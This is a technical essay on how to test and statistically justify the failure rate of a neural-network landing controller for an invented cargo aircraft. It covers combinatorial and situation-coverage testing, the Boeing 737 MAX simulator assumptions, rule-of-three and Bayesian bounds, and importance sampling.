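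Coverage of real operations is low in the table because a test set built for variety is full of landings that hardly ever happen. Fifty landings picked at random from flight records would resemble most of what the fleet does, but they would probably not include an engine failure. If an engine fails in one landing in 100,000, 1% of landings are in strong gusts, and the two are independent, they occur together in one landing in 10 million. A simulation of a million landings in realistic proportions would then have about a 90% chance of not including the combination.

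A failure-rate claim needs both a variety of scenarios and a measure of how often each one occurs in real operation, called its exposure rate. Multiplying the exposure rate by the conditional failure probability, which is the chance that the controller fails once the scenario has occurred, gives the scenario's contribution to the overall failure rate. If an engine failure and strong gusts coincided in one of every 10 million landings, and the landing controller lost control in one of every 100 of those, the combination would contribute one loss of control per billion landings. That is half of the aircraft's entire allowance, and realistic sampling would probably miss the combination. How many runs it takes to establish the "one in 100" is a separate, statistical question.

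### Combinations of conditions

Ten parameters at five levels each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. If each simulated landing takes one second of processor time, 1,000 processors can run the whole grid in under three hours. But adding sensor faults, control-surface wear, runway slope and so on could easily bring the total to twenty parameters. The grid would then have about 95 trillion combinations, and the same processors would need about 3,000 years.

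Combinatorial testing replaces the full grid with a much smaller set of tests that includes every combination of values for any t parameters, where t is two, three or more. Mathematicians call such a set a covering array. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) defines it as a table with one row per test and one column per parameter, in which every possible combination of values in any t columns appears in at least one row.

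Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,125. A single landing covers 45 of these, so a developer needs at least 25 landings to cover every pairwise combination. Ten parameters also form 120 triples with 125 combinations each, or 15,000 in total. A single landing covers 120 of these, so covering every three-way combination takes at least 125 landings.

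| Goal | Combinations with ten parameters | Combinations with twenty parameters | Landings needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1,125 | 4,750 | 25 |
| Every triple | 15,000 | 142,500 | 125 |
| Every set of six | 3,281,250 | 605,625,000 | 15,625 |
| Full grid | 9,765,625 | About 95 trillion | The whole grid |

Grömping describes designs with exactly 25 and 125 landings, but they hold only six five-level parameters. Ten such parameters cannot fit into 25 landings. To cover every pair of levels in 25 landings, each pair must appear exactly once, so no other landing can share two levels with the first. Each of the first landing's ten levels must still appear in four other landings, which would take 40 landings, and only 24 remain.

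Fifty landings are enough, however, to cover every pair of parameters. The developer arranges the ten parameters in two rows of five and uses a 25-landing design twice. In the first 25 landings, the two parameters in each column follow the same sequence of levels, and any two parameters from different columns take every combination of levels. In the other 25, the parameters in each row share a sequence, and the two parameters in each column take every combination. The same method works for up to 36 parameters, arranged in six rows of six. Going from ten parameters to twenty therefore multiplies the number of landings in the full grid by almost 10 million but leaves the pairwise test at 50.

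The case for testing small combinations of parameters rests on studies of software faults by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two parameters cause most software failures, and nearly all failures involve no more than six. One example is a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, which a test of every pair can expose. Testing pairs alone is often not enough, however, and Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite investigations in which it could identify between 50% and 97% of faults. NIST's researchers therefore recommend covering combinations of four to six parameters, which in several studies found every fault that exhaustive testing did. NIST also suggests measuring the share of combinations that an existing test set covers, which a developer can do even if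 the set was not built as a covering array.

Pairwise testing can miss a landing failure that depends on three conditions. Suppose the wind blows at 20 knots from the left, the left engine has failed, and the aircraft is flying slowly. The wind and the thrust of the right engine both tend to turn the nose to the left. The rudder has to counter both, but it produces less force at low airspeed. The controller might land safely under any two of these conditions but not have enough rudder force under all three. Three parameters with five levels each have 125 combinations, so 50 landings include at most 40% of them, and the developer could easily miss this one. Three-way testing would include it, but could miss a failure that also required a wet runway.

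It is unclear whether NIST's rule applies to a learned controller. The studies examined conventional software, where a programmer writes conditions that typically compare a few variables. A network's command depends on all its inputs at once, so a failure could require eight mildly unfavourable conditions combined. A developer could guard against the simplest version of this with a few extra simulations of landings in which every condition is as bad as the domain allows, but the worst case for a network need not lie at the extremes.

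A hazardous condition may also lie between the tested levels. Tests at 10 and 20 knots of crosswind don't establish how the controller behaves at 13 knots unless it behaves similarly throughout the interval. That assumption is reasonable for a hand-written control law with smooth equations, but for a neural network it should be checked, for instance by drawing each test value at random from within its interval.

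### Gust sequences and the timing of faults

Some conditions do not fit a grid at any resolution. A gust is a sequence of wind speeds, and the order matters because a lull just after the controller has corrected for a gust may be worse than the gust itself. The invented aircraft takes about 45 seconds to descend from 500 feet, so even if the wind changed only once a second and had only five possible strengths, there would be 5⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10³¹, sequences. A single "gust strength" parameter reduces these to five levels.

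The effect of a fault depends on when it occurs. At 50 commands per second, the landing consists of about 2,250 time steps, and an engine can fail at any of them. A failure at 400 feet leaves the controller time to recover. The same failure at 20 feet, as the controller raises the nose to touch down, may cause a wing to hit the ground. Two independent faults have about 5 million possible timings. A grid with the parameters "engine failed" and "height sensor failed" would treat them all as one combination.

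If the controller loses control only when the engine fails within one particular half-second, a developer who tests five fixed failure times, nine seconds apart, will probably miss the problem. A failure at a random moment has a one in 90 chance of hitting that window, so 300 landings with random failure times have about a 96% chance of hitting it at least once. For conditions that unfold in time, developers generally do better to describe a random process, such as turbulence of a given intensity, and simulate many different realisations of it. A grid can still define the intensities, but it doesn't show how many sequences were tested at each one, so a claim to have "covered strong gusts" should include the number of realisations as well as the intensity.

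Engineers cannot fully script a landing in advance because the controller's commands determine where the aircraft will be when the next gust arrives. They can only set the starting conditions and the rules by which wind, faults and traffic develop.

### Situation coverage

*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019), from the University of York, presents a testing method built around that idea. It defines a situation as a starting state together with rules for what can happen next, and situation coverage as the proportion of all possible situations that a test set has exercised. The paper compares this with three more common measures: how much of the system's code or structure the tests exercise, how many requirements they check, and how many fixed sequences of events they play through. A car may have no code or requirement for overtaking an unusually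 wide vehicle, in which case tests derived from code or requirements would never include that situation, however thorough they were.

Another argument is independence, since developers who overlook something in the design are likely to overlook it in the tests too. Hawkins and Alexander expect people who describe the surroundings to make mistakes as well, but probably different ones.

Their experiment produced less than they had hoped. They wrote a simple simulation of a car searching for a destination on a road network with parked and moving cars, and added faults to the car's controller. They described each situation by three distances: from the destination to the previous junction, from the destination to the nearest obstacle, and from the car's start to the destination. Each distance had six levels, which gave 216 combinations, or cells. One test generator created random maps and simulated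 only those that fell in an empty cell. The other simulated every random map it created, and both had the same amount of computing time.

| Result, averaged over five repetitions | Guided by situation coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells covered, of 216 | About 170 (80%) | About 78 (36%) |
| Deliberate faults found, of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

The guided generator covered more than twice as many cells but found the same faults. In a further set of runs, coverage was only weakly related to the share of runs that found a fault. Guided tests showed the clearest gain on two faults that affect overtaking, which they triggered more often because their journeys were longer.

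The faults used in the comparison were probably too easy to find. About a third of runs had an accident even without a deliberate fault, so Hawkins and Alexander kept only the seven of their 20 faults that were obvious enough to stand out. Random testing found these easily. They expect situation coverage to help more with mature software, where the remaining faults need several conditions at once or a particular sequence of events. That seems plausible for a landing controller late in development, but their experiment did not test it. For now, a coverage percentage is best read as a measure of how varied the tests were, not of how many faults remain.

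Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, applied the method to a drone that inspects mines. Their simulator reproduces a mine that researchers had recreated in a laboratory and scanned with lasers. The drone starts in an open area, flies into the mine, turns a corner, passes close to a wall and returns. The team defined situations by five yes-or-no questions:

- Does the mission require turning a corner?
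- Is there an obstacle on the path?
- Is at least one waypoint near a wall?
- Is the mine completely dark?
- Is a person present?

These give 32 situations. The program picks situations at random, marks each on a grid and simulates it. During the simulation, a monitor checks two safety requirements: the drone must not collide with anything, and it must slow down and avoid a collision when it detects a person within a set distance. The monitor logs every violation with its position and time.

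In total darkness, the drone used its depth camera to get round the corner, but then flew into a bar. The method should produce results like this one, which gives engineers a reason to require lighting or to exclude darkness from the operational design domain.

To test the method itself, the team introduced three faults, using the guide words of a standard hazard study:

| Guide word | Fault | Result |
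|---|---|---|
| Late | The drone detects a person three seconds late | It failed to slow down |
| Unintended | It receives a false collision signal every 20 seconds | It hit a wall |
| More | It treats a waypoint as reached from too far away | It went off course and collided |

SCALOFT detected all three faults. Proma and colleagues tried only these three, which they describe as small, so the result is weak evidence on whether 32 situations are enough. They do not claim that 32 is enough. Their full description of the mine also includes dust, methane, moisture, airflow and machinery, which produce thousands of combinations, and they call the space of situations limitless. The paper gives no final coverage figure, but even 100% would have meant 32 situations out of those thousands.

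### Completeness and representativeness of data

Regulators face a similar problem with the data that developers use to train and test a network. Completeness roughly means that the data reach every part of the operational design domain, and representativeness means that their proportions match real operation. Completeness resembles coverage of parameters and their combinations, while representativeness resembles coverage of real operations.

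EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a two-year research project that looked for practical ways to assess completeness and representativeness. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the work, and the conclusions are theirs, not EASA's official position. They identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness. They then tried commercial tools and methods from the literature, first on small data sets and later on three aviation problems: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and advising drones how to avoid collisions.

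According to the summary of EASA's *MLEAP* findings, none of the methods could isolate even a few of the factors, mostly because they were designed for other purposes. The consortium calls the information the methods provide "fuzzy" and says it needs rigorous expert analysis. Analysis of the speech data produced nothing helpful. The consortium still considered the methods worthwhile for organising an assessment and recommended combining several of them, because none was sufficient alone.

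In the drone collision-avoidance problem, the domain is fully known and small enough for a developer to compare the network with every entry in the tables it replaces. The tables have about 600 million entries, indexed by seven quantities such as the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and both aircraft's speeds. Agreement with the tables does not show that the tables are right, a limitation that the consortium acknowledges.

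A landing controller has no table of correct commands to compare with, and its situation includes the recent history of the wind. The consortium found little or no research that deals directly with completeness and representativeness for data with many dimensions. According to the executive summary, high dimensionality quickly makes it infeasible to sample the input space exhaustively.

Its most useful practical recommendation is to use the operational design domain to decide beforehand which data to collect, and then use the trained model's errors to find where the data need improvement. For the cargo aircraft, completeness is the easier part, since the simulator can generate as many landings as necessary in any declared condition. But it can't supply how often each condition occurs in practice. Those frequencies have to come from wind measurements, maintenance records and flight logs, and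 an error in them will carry through to the claimed failure rate.

### Scenarios nobody listed

All of this assumes a list of conditions to cover. The developer also has to consider scenarios that are not on any list, such as a crop duster crossing the approach, or plastic sheeting blowing off a building site into an engine. Nobody can calculate the probability of a scenario that nobody has thought of, but the developer can estimate how often new kinds of scenario will turn up.

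The method is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose an operator has logged 10,000 real flight hours with similar aircraft and sorted everything out of the ordinary into scenario types. Some types, like strong gusts, occur hundreds of times. Twelve types occur exactly once. The estimated rate of types that are not yet in the log is the number seen exactly once divided by the hours:

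12 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0012 per flight hour

That is one new type about every 830 hours. The log in this example is invented, but the reasoning is general. Deleting one event from the log would remove its type only if the event were one of the 12 that are the only examples of their type. Each of those 12 was of a new type when it occurred, so new types have been appearing at about 12 per 10,000 hours.

The derivation assumes that each type i occurs at random at a constant average rate λᵢ per hour. The chance of not seeing type i in T hours is e^(−λᵢT), so the expected total rate of the unseen types is the sum of λᵢe^(−λᵢT) over all types. The chance of seeing type i exactly once is λᵢTe^(−λᵢT), so the expected number of types seen exactly once is T times that sum. Dividing the observed number of types seen exactly once by T therefore estimates the total rate of the unseen types, even if the number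 of types is unknown.

The tolerated rate for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. Events outside the listed scenarios occur at a rate of 0.0012 per flight hour, about a million times higher. Simulating only the listed scenarios therefore cannot support the target, even if the controller passes every run. To meet the target, the controller would have to survive all but about one in 1.2 million of the unlisted events, or something else would have to keep the aircraft safe.

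The 830 hours is an estimate of how often unfamiliar events occur, not how often the aircraft will crash. Most new scenario types are probably harmless, and a controller trained on a wide range of conditions may handle many of the hazardous ones. The estimate does not measure how dangerous the events are or predict what they will be.

The estimate has other weaknesses:

- It depends on how finely the analyst divides the types. If "strong gust" becomes "strong gust from the north-west on a wet runway at dusk", many more types will occur only once. A developer who wanted a low estimate could merge them. The definitions should therefore be fixed before anyone counts.
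- Twelve is a small count. By chance, the same operation might have produced eight or 16.
- The log must come from real operations. A simulator generates only the kinds of event that its engineers built into it, so a simulated log would soon give an estimate of zero.
- The future has to resemble the past. A new airport, or a first winter, can bring scenario types at a much higher rate.

More logging lowers the estimate only slowly. Even if just one scenario type had been seen exactly once, the estimate would stay above one in a billion until the log reached a billion hours. The log is more useful as a source of scenarios, since engineers can add each new type to the simulated set and track whether new types appear less often.

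### The Boeing 737 MAX simulator tests

In the Boeing 737 MAX case, the hazard was on the list and Boeing had tested it in a simulator, but the test scenario left out the hazard's cause and most of its side effects. The case did not involve a learned component.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later.

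According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had identified unintended MCAS activation as a hazard, and its pilots had assessed it in an engineering flight simulator, including activation up to the system's maximum authority. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the stabilizer movement, counter it and, if it continued, follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

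Boeing created the hazard in the simulator by moving the stabilizer at the rate and for the length of time that MCAS would have. The pilots felt heavier control forces, saw the trim wheel turn and had indications of the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests concerned how pilots responded, whatever the cause, so it did not simulate a failed angle-of-attack sensor.

A failed sensor does more than trigger MCAS. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. MCAS started to push the nose down only after the crew had retracted the flaps, and it did so more than 20 times. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a similar failure, with a difference of about 59 degrees, led to the crash of Ethiopian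 Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 people.

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew survived the same false reading, eventually switching off the electric trim after several MCAS activations. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts on the pilots, and recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider all possible alerts when they assume pilots will respond promptly and correctly.

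Boeing's tests covered every hazard on the list and simulated stabilizer movement up to the limit of what MCAS could command. More runs of the same test would not have helped, because the scenario omitted the alerts. Combinatorial testing would have combined the stabilizer movement with the column shaker only if someone had already made the shaker a parameter. To find that combination, engineers have to start from a cause, such as a broken sensor, and trace everything it affects.

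A simulated test of an uncrewed cargo aircraft can omit the fault that would cause the hazard in real flight. For example, a developer might test the network's recovery from a sudden nose-down movement by deflecting the simulated elevator while every sensor works perfectly. If a false airspeed reading causes the movement in real flight, the network will have to recover while still receiving that reading. The simulation should therefore introduce the fault at the sensor and let the nose-down movement result from it.

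A common cause can also make the estimated exposure rates badly wrong. If an engine failure and an airspeed sensor failure each occur in one landing in 100,000, a developer who treats them as independent will expect both in one landing in 10 billion and may leave the combination out. But a single flock of birds can cause both at once. The declared domain requires the controller to handle either failure alone, but not both together.

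## How many simulated flights a failure-rate claim needs

Suppose the invented cargo aircraft completes a million simulated landings without losing control, in conditions that occur as often as they would in service. A controller that loses control once in 10 million landings would have about a 90% chance of completing them all without a loss, so the result makes high failure probabilities implausible but does not show that the probability is zero. Premise 3 of the safety case, that the number of runs supports the claimed failure rate, depends on how high the failure probability could still be.

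### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that one landing ends in loss of control. If the landings are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. A million simulated landings without a failure therefore give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of three in a million. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9.

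A 95% confidence level means that a controller with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. That does not make it 95% likely that this controller's failure rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what there was reason to believe about the controller before the test.

The limit for the cargo aircraft is two losses of control per billion landings, so the developer needs 1.5 billion landings without one. For a controller that works throughout the flight, the limit is one per billion hours, which requires three billion hours without a loss of control, or about 342,000 years.

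A good controller can also fail this test. One with a failure rate half the limit would get through 1.5 billion landings without a failure only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be about 1/28 of the limit. The developer can instead plan a test that allows one failure, but the bound is then 4.7/n, so the test would need about 2.4 billion landings. The developer has to choose between these plans beforehand, because extending a campaign after each failure until the result looks acceptable gives a bad controller extra chances to pass.

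### The infeasibility arguments

In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that testing could not establish failure rates like one in a billion. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once every 10 billion hours or so, so a tester would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

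They then examined three ways around this:

- Testing and fixing. Engineers can remove each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improving trend. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to published data on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability had fallen from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 after six fixes. At that pace the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last bug would take 340,000 years. The six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.
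- Testing faster than real time. A system that receives one input a month could go through its lifetime of inputs in days. A flight controller receives ten or more a second, and Butler and Finelli assumed that each test would take at least as long as real operation, because the tester also has to check the answer.
- Voting between several versions. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million executions and fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion. Independence is the weak point. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence predicts.

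Suppose a developer trains three networks and lets them vote. Each network fails once in 100,000 hours, but a shared weakness makes all three fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. The developer would then conclude that the networks fail independently and calculate a failure rate several hundred times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which treats the failure rate λ as uncertain and updates beliefs about it as evidence arrives. If every value of λ seems equally plausible beforehand, then after t₀ clean hours the belief about λ has density t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over that belief:

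∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Someone with no other evidence needs to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

A stronger starting belief helps, but it has to be almost as strong as the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their most favourable example, the observer must start out believing there is a 46% chance that it will last that long, so the test raises the estimate by only four percentage points.

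Data from one command and control system show how slowly debugging improves a program. The expected time to the next failure was 1/22 of the total test time so far after 40 failures, and 1/70 after 130. Common faults appear first and rare ones remain, so each fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less.

The industry responded by leaving the number out of its software standards. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes avionics guidance that gives no method for predicting software reliability, because the available ones "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini thought it evasive for a regulator to demand a very low failure probability and then accept evidence of good practice because nobody can show that the software meets it. They preferred to design the wider system so that it does not need such reliable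 software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands.

### Credit for prior evidence

Testing is rarely the only evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a way to include the other evidence without requiring an assessor to state a complete set of prior beliefs. The assessor gives only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below ε", where ε is the developer's engineering goal. Many sets of prior beliefs fit that statement, and the method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

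For a failure-free test, the least favourable case puts all the confidence exactly at ε and all the doubt just above p, the rate that the developer wants to claim. If θ is the prior confidence and c the confidence wanted at the end, the number of clean runs works out as

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied the Bayesian method to self-driving cars. The claim was a death rate no higher than that of American human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the goal was a rate 100 times lower. At 95% confidence, the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death. The Bayesian method requires 69 million with 90% prior confidence in the goal, but 476 million with only 10%, so it can also increase the number of miles a developer needs.

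For the cargo aircraft, the same 90% confidence in a goal 100 times better than the limit would reduce the number of clean landings needed from 1.5 billion to about 380 million. The reduction is worthwhile but only fourfold, and the developer would have to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple, conventionally verified safety system that backs up the learned one. It seems much harder to justify for a network on its own. No amount of further testing can support a claim better than the goal, ε.

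### What fast simulation changes

Fast simulation can shorten the testing, although Butler and Finelli did not expect accelerated testing to help with flight controllers. A thousand machines, each simulating flight at 1,000 times real speed, would complete three billion flight hours in 3,000 hours, or 125 days. If a simulated landing takes one second of processor time, 1,000 processors would finish the cargo aircraft's 1.5 billion landings in about 17 days.

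In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and accepted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They also objected to being credited with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. In their view, the doubt is now about whether to trust the test harness and the oracle, the program that decides whether each run passed. An oracle that checked only vertical speed at touchdown would pass a landing in which a wingtip struck the runway.

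Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the simulator contains an error that hides a loss of control, and that the hidden failure would occur once in 100,000 real landings. This possibility alone adds one in 100 million to the expected failure probability per landing, which is five times the limit. Another billion simulated landings would not reduce it, because the error would hide the failure in those too.

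Zhao and colleagues mention that by 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. The simulated total is about 36 times the 275 million miles that the rule of three requires, but it would support a failure-rate claim only if crashes were as frequent per mile in the simulator as on real roads. The simulator's fidelity therefore matters more than the number of runs.

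### Splitting the failure rate by scenario class

Most of the 1.5 billion landings would be uneventful. The developer can save time by simulating the dangerous ones directly and accounting separately for how rare they are. If the list of scenario classes is complete and the classes do not overlap, the total failure rate is

P = Σ (exposure rate × conditional failure probability)

Suppose the developer budgets one failure in 10 billion flight hours for each of ten classes, for a total of one in a billion. If an engine fails during landing once in 100,000 flight hours, the controller may lose control in at most one of every 100,000 such landings. By the rule of three, 300,000 clean runs support that limit at 95% confidence. Severe gusts are more common, at perhaps one in 1,000 flight hours, so the controller may lose control in at most one of every 10 million gusts. Supporting that limit takes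 30 million clean runs.

The figures are per flight hour, but they also apply to the cargo aircraft's limit per landing. Its flights last two hours, so the exposure rate and the budget are both twice as large per landing as per flight hour, and their ratio stays the same.

Ten 95% bounds do not give 95% confidence in the total, because each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong and the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. To have 95% confidence in all ten at once, the developer can allow each a 0.5% chance of error. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes ln 200, or about 5.3, and the requirements rise to 530,000 engine failures and 53 million severe gusts.

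| Class (invented rates) | Occurrences per flight hour | Clean runs, each class at 95% | Clean runs, all ten classes jointly at 95% | Clean runs for the total only, at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure during landing | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 530,000 | 30,000 |
| Severe gust | 1 in 1,000 | 30 million | 53 million | 3 million |
| Ordinary landing | 1 in 2 | 15 billion | 26 billion | 1.5 billion |

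The last column comes from a less demanding claim, which limits only the total failure rate. About 30,000 engine failures and 3 million severe gusts would occur in three billion flight hours. Suppose the developer simulates that many of each, with matching numbers for the other classes, and sees no controller failure. If the true total were one in a billion per hour, the runs would produce three failures on average, with a 5% chance of none. The runs therefore support the claim about the total as well as three billion failure-free hours would, but they support much less about any single class. The engine-failure runs show only that this class contributes no more than one in a billion per hour, which is ten times its budget.

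The table also shows that the class of ordinary landings needs as many runs as it did without the decomposition. The decomposition reduces the number of runs only for the rare classes, so the developer gets the full benefit only if something other than sampling covers ordinary landings.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines sampling with proof in this way. In its example, an automated solver proves that a safety monitor gives a safe result for every input below 50. The tool then runs the program only on the remaining inputs, which make up about 0.6% of what the monitor receives. Each of these runs is 176 times more informative than a run on an input drawn from the whole range. The tool handles deterministic programs with whole-number inputs and simple arithmetic, so a neural network flying through turbulence is well beyond it. The same principle still applies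 to the cargo aircraft. If a proof or a strong engineering argument covered its ordinary landings, the largest remaining number in the last column would be 3 million.

### What the decomposition assumes

The calculation multiplies simulated results by exposure rates, which come from outside the simulator and are also uncertain. If an operator has seen one engine failure in 100,000 flight hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 4.7 in 100,000 hours. A cautious developer would use that bound instead of the observed rate and need almost five times as many runs. A full calculation would also split the 5% chance of error between the exposure rates and the simulated results.

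Runs within a class also need to reflect how often each condition occurs in real flight. The "severe gust" class covers a range of strengths, and most severe gusts are near the weak end. If engineers spread their 30 million runs evenly over that range, the observed failure proportion will be too high. If they stop the range at the strongest gust on record, the proportion may be too low.

The runs must also be independent. A deterministic simulator started twice from the same random seed repeats the same landing, so the second run adds no evidence. Suppose the developer has 300,000 different wind sequences and flies each one 100 times with small changes in landing weight. If the wind alone determines whether the controller fails, the 30 million runs count as only about 300,000 independent runs, and a bound calculated from all 30 million is 100 times too low. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The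 Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation and still get a conservative bound from failure-free tests.

The sum omits scenarios that nobody listed, and the simulated runs provide no evidence about them. In the invented flight log, new kinds of event were still appearing at about 0.0012 per flight hour, higher than the exposure rate of the severe gusts.

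Retraining causes the most trouble in practice, because developers normally improve a controller by finding and fixing its failures. Suppose the controller loses control in one of the 300,000 engine-failure landings, the developer retrains it on that landing, and it then passes all 300,000. The developer has changed the controller until it passed those particular tests, so the results are no longer a random sample of its behaviour, and the developer needs 300,000 new landings.

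Repeated attempts weaken the claim, even with new landings each time. A controller whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one campaign. If the developer retrains it ten times without improving it, and tests each version on fresh landings, the chance that at least one version passes is 40%. The developer can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the attempts in advance, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. The cargo aircraft's first campaign would then need 1.8 billion clean landings, the second 2.2 billion and the third 2.5 billion. A reviewer would also need a record of every campaign, including the failed ones.

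Durand and colleagues recommend that the team running the certification tests give the developers only a general description of the conditions in which failures occur, not the failed cases. That would keep the test set usable for longer, but it would not remove the need to count attempts, because a general description still helps the developers to pass.

Evidence from an earlier version can reduce the testing a new version needs, but only if the assessor is confident enough that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues considered a car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim given 90% prior confidence that it met its engineering goal. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed with no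 earlier miles to count, because the 90% prior confidence applied to the old version. After retraining, an assessor would need strong evidence to be 99% sure that nothing got worse.

### Importance sampling

Simulating only engine failures and then multiplying the result by their rate is a simple form of importance sampling, in which the developer simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and weights each result to correct for the difference. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes using this method to estimate how often two aircraft come dangerously close, because plain simulation of a one-in-a-billion event would take billions of encounters.

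Let x describe the conditions in a landing, let p(x) be the probability density of those conditions in real operation, and let f(x) be 1 if the controller fails and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the average of f over real conditions. Multiplying and dividing by another density q(x) changes nothing:

P = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx = ∫ f(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The second integral is an average over conditions drawn from q. The developer can therefore draw n landings from q, called the proposal distribution, and calculate

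P ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Each failure counts with weight p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), which is below 1 when the proposal q makes those conditions more common than they really are. The estimate is correct on average if q gives some probability to every condition in which the controller can fail.

Suppose the strongest gust in a landing follows a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from its mean, and the controller loses control whenever an upward gust exceeds 4.5. The true failure probability P is then 3.4 in a million. With plain sampling, the relative error of the estimate after n runs is about 1/√(nP), so a 10% error takes 100/P runs, or about 29 million. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives an equivalent rule, that a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ takes 10^(r+2) plain samples. Estimating the probability this precisely takes about 33 times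 as many runs as the rule of three requires to show that it lies below a limit.

Now suppose the developer draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4.5. Half of the simulated landings end in loss of control. The weight of a gust of strength x is

p(x)/q(x) = exp(10.125 − 4.5x)

A gust of 5 standard deviations gets a weight of about 4 in a million because such gusts are about 240,000 times more common in the simulation than in reality. With n runs, the relative error of the estimate is about √(5.1/n), so the developer needs about 500 runs for an error of 10%, instead of 29 million.

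The 5.1 is the variance of a single weighted run divided by P². The average of the squared weights over the failures is exp(20.25) × Φ(−9), where Φ(−9) is the chance that a normal variable falls 9 standard deviations below its mean. This equals 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹, or 6.1 times P², and subtracting 1 from 6.1 gives 5.1.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose that downward gusts beyond 4.5 standard deviations also cause a loss of control, so that the true probability is 6.8 in a million. A distribution centred on +4.5 produces a gust below −4.5 about once in 10¹⁹ draws, so in practice the developer never sees one. The 500 runs give an estimate of 3.4 in a million, half the true value, with a calculated error of 10%. The calculated error doesn't reflect the missed failures because it comes from the same runs. The estimate is still mathematically right on average, but only because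 the one run in 10¹⁹ with such a gust would carry an enormous weight.

If the developer knows about both kinds of gust, drawing half of the gusts from a distribution centred on +4.5 and half from one centred on −4.5 solves the problem, again with about 500 runs in total. If the developer does not know about the downward gusts, adding a share of plain runs hardly helps, since only one in about 290,000 would contain a strong enough downward gust. A varied set of test landings, of the kind developers build for coverage, is a better safeguard, because a single landing in a very strong downward gust would reveal the second region.

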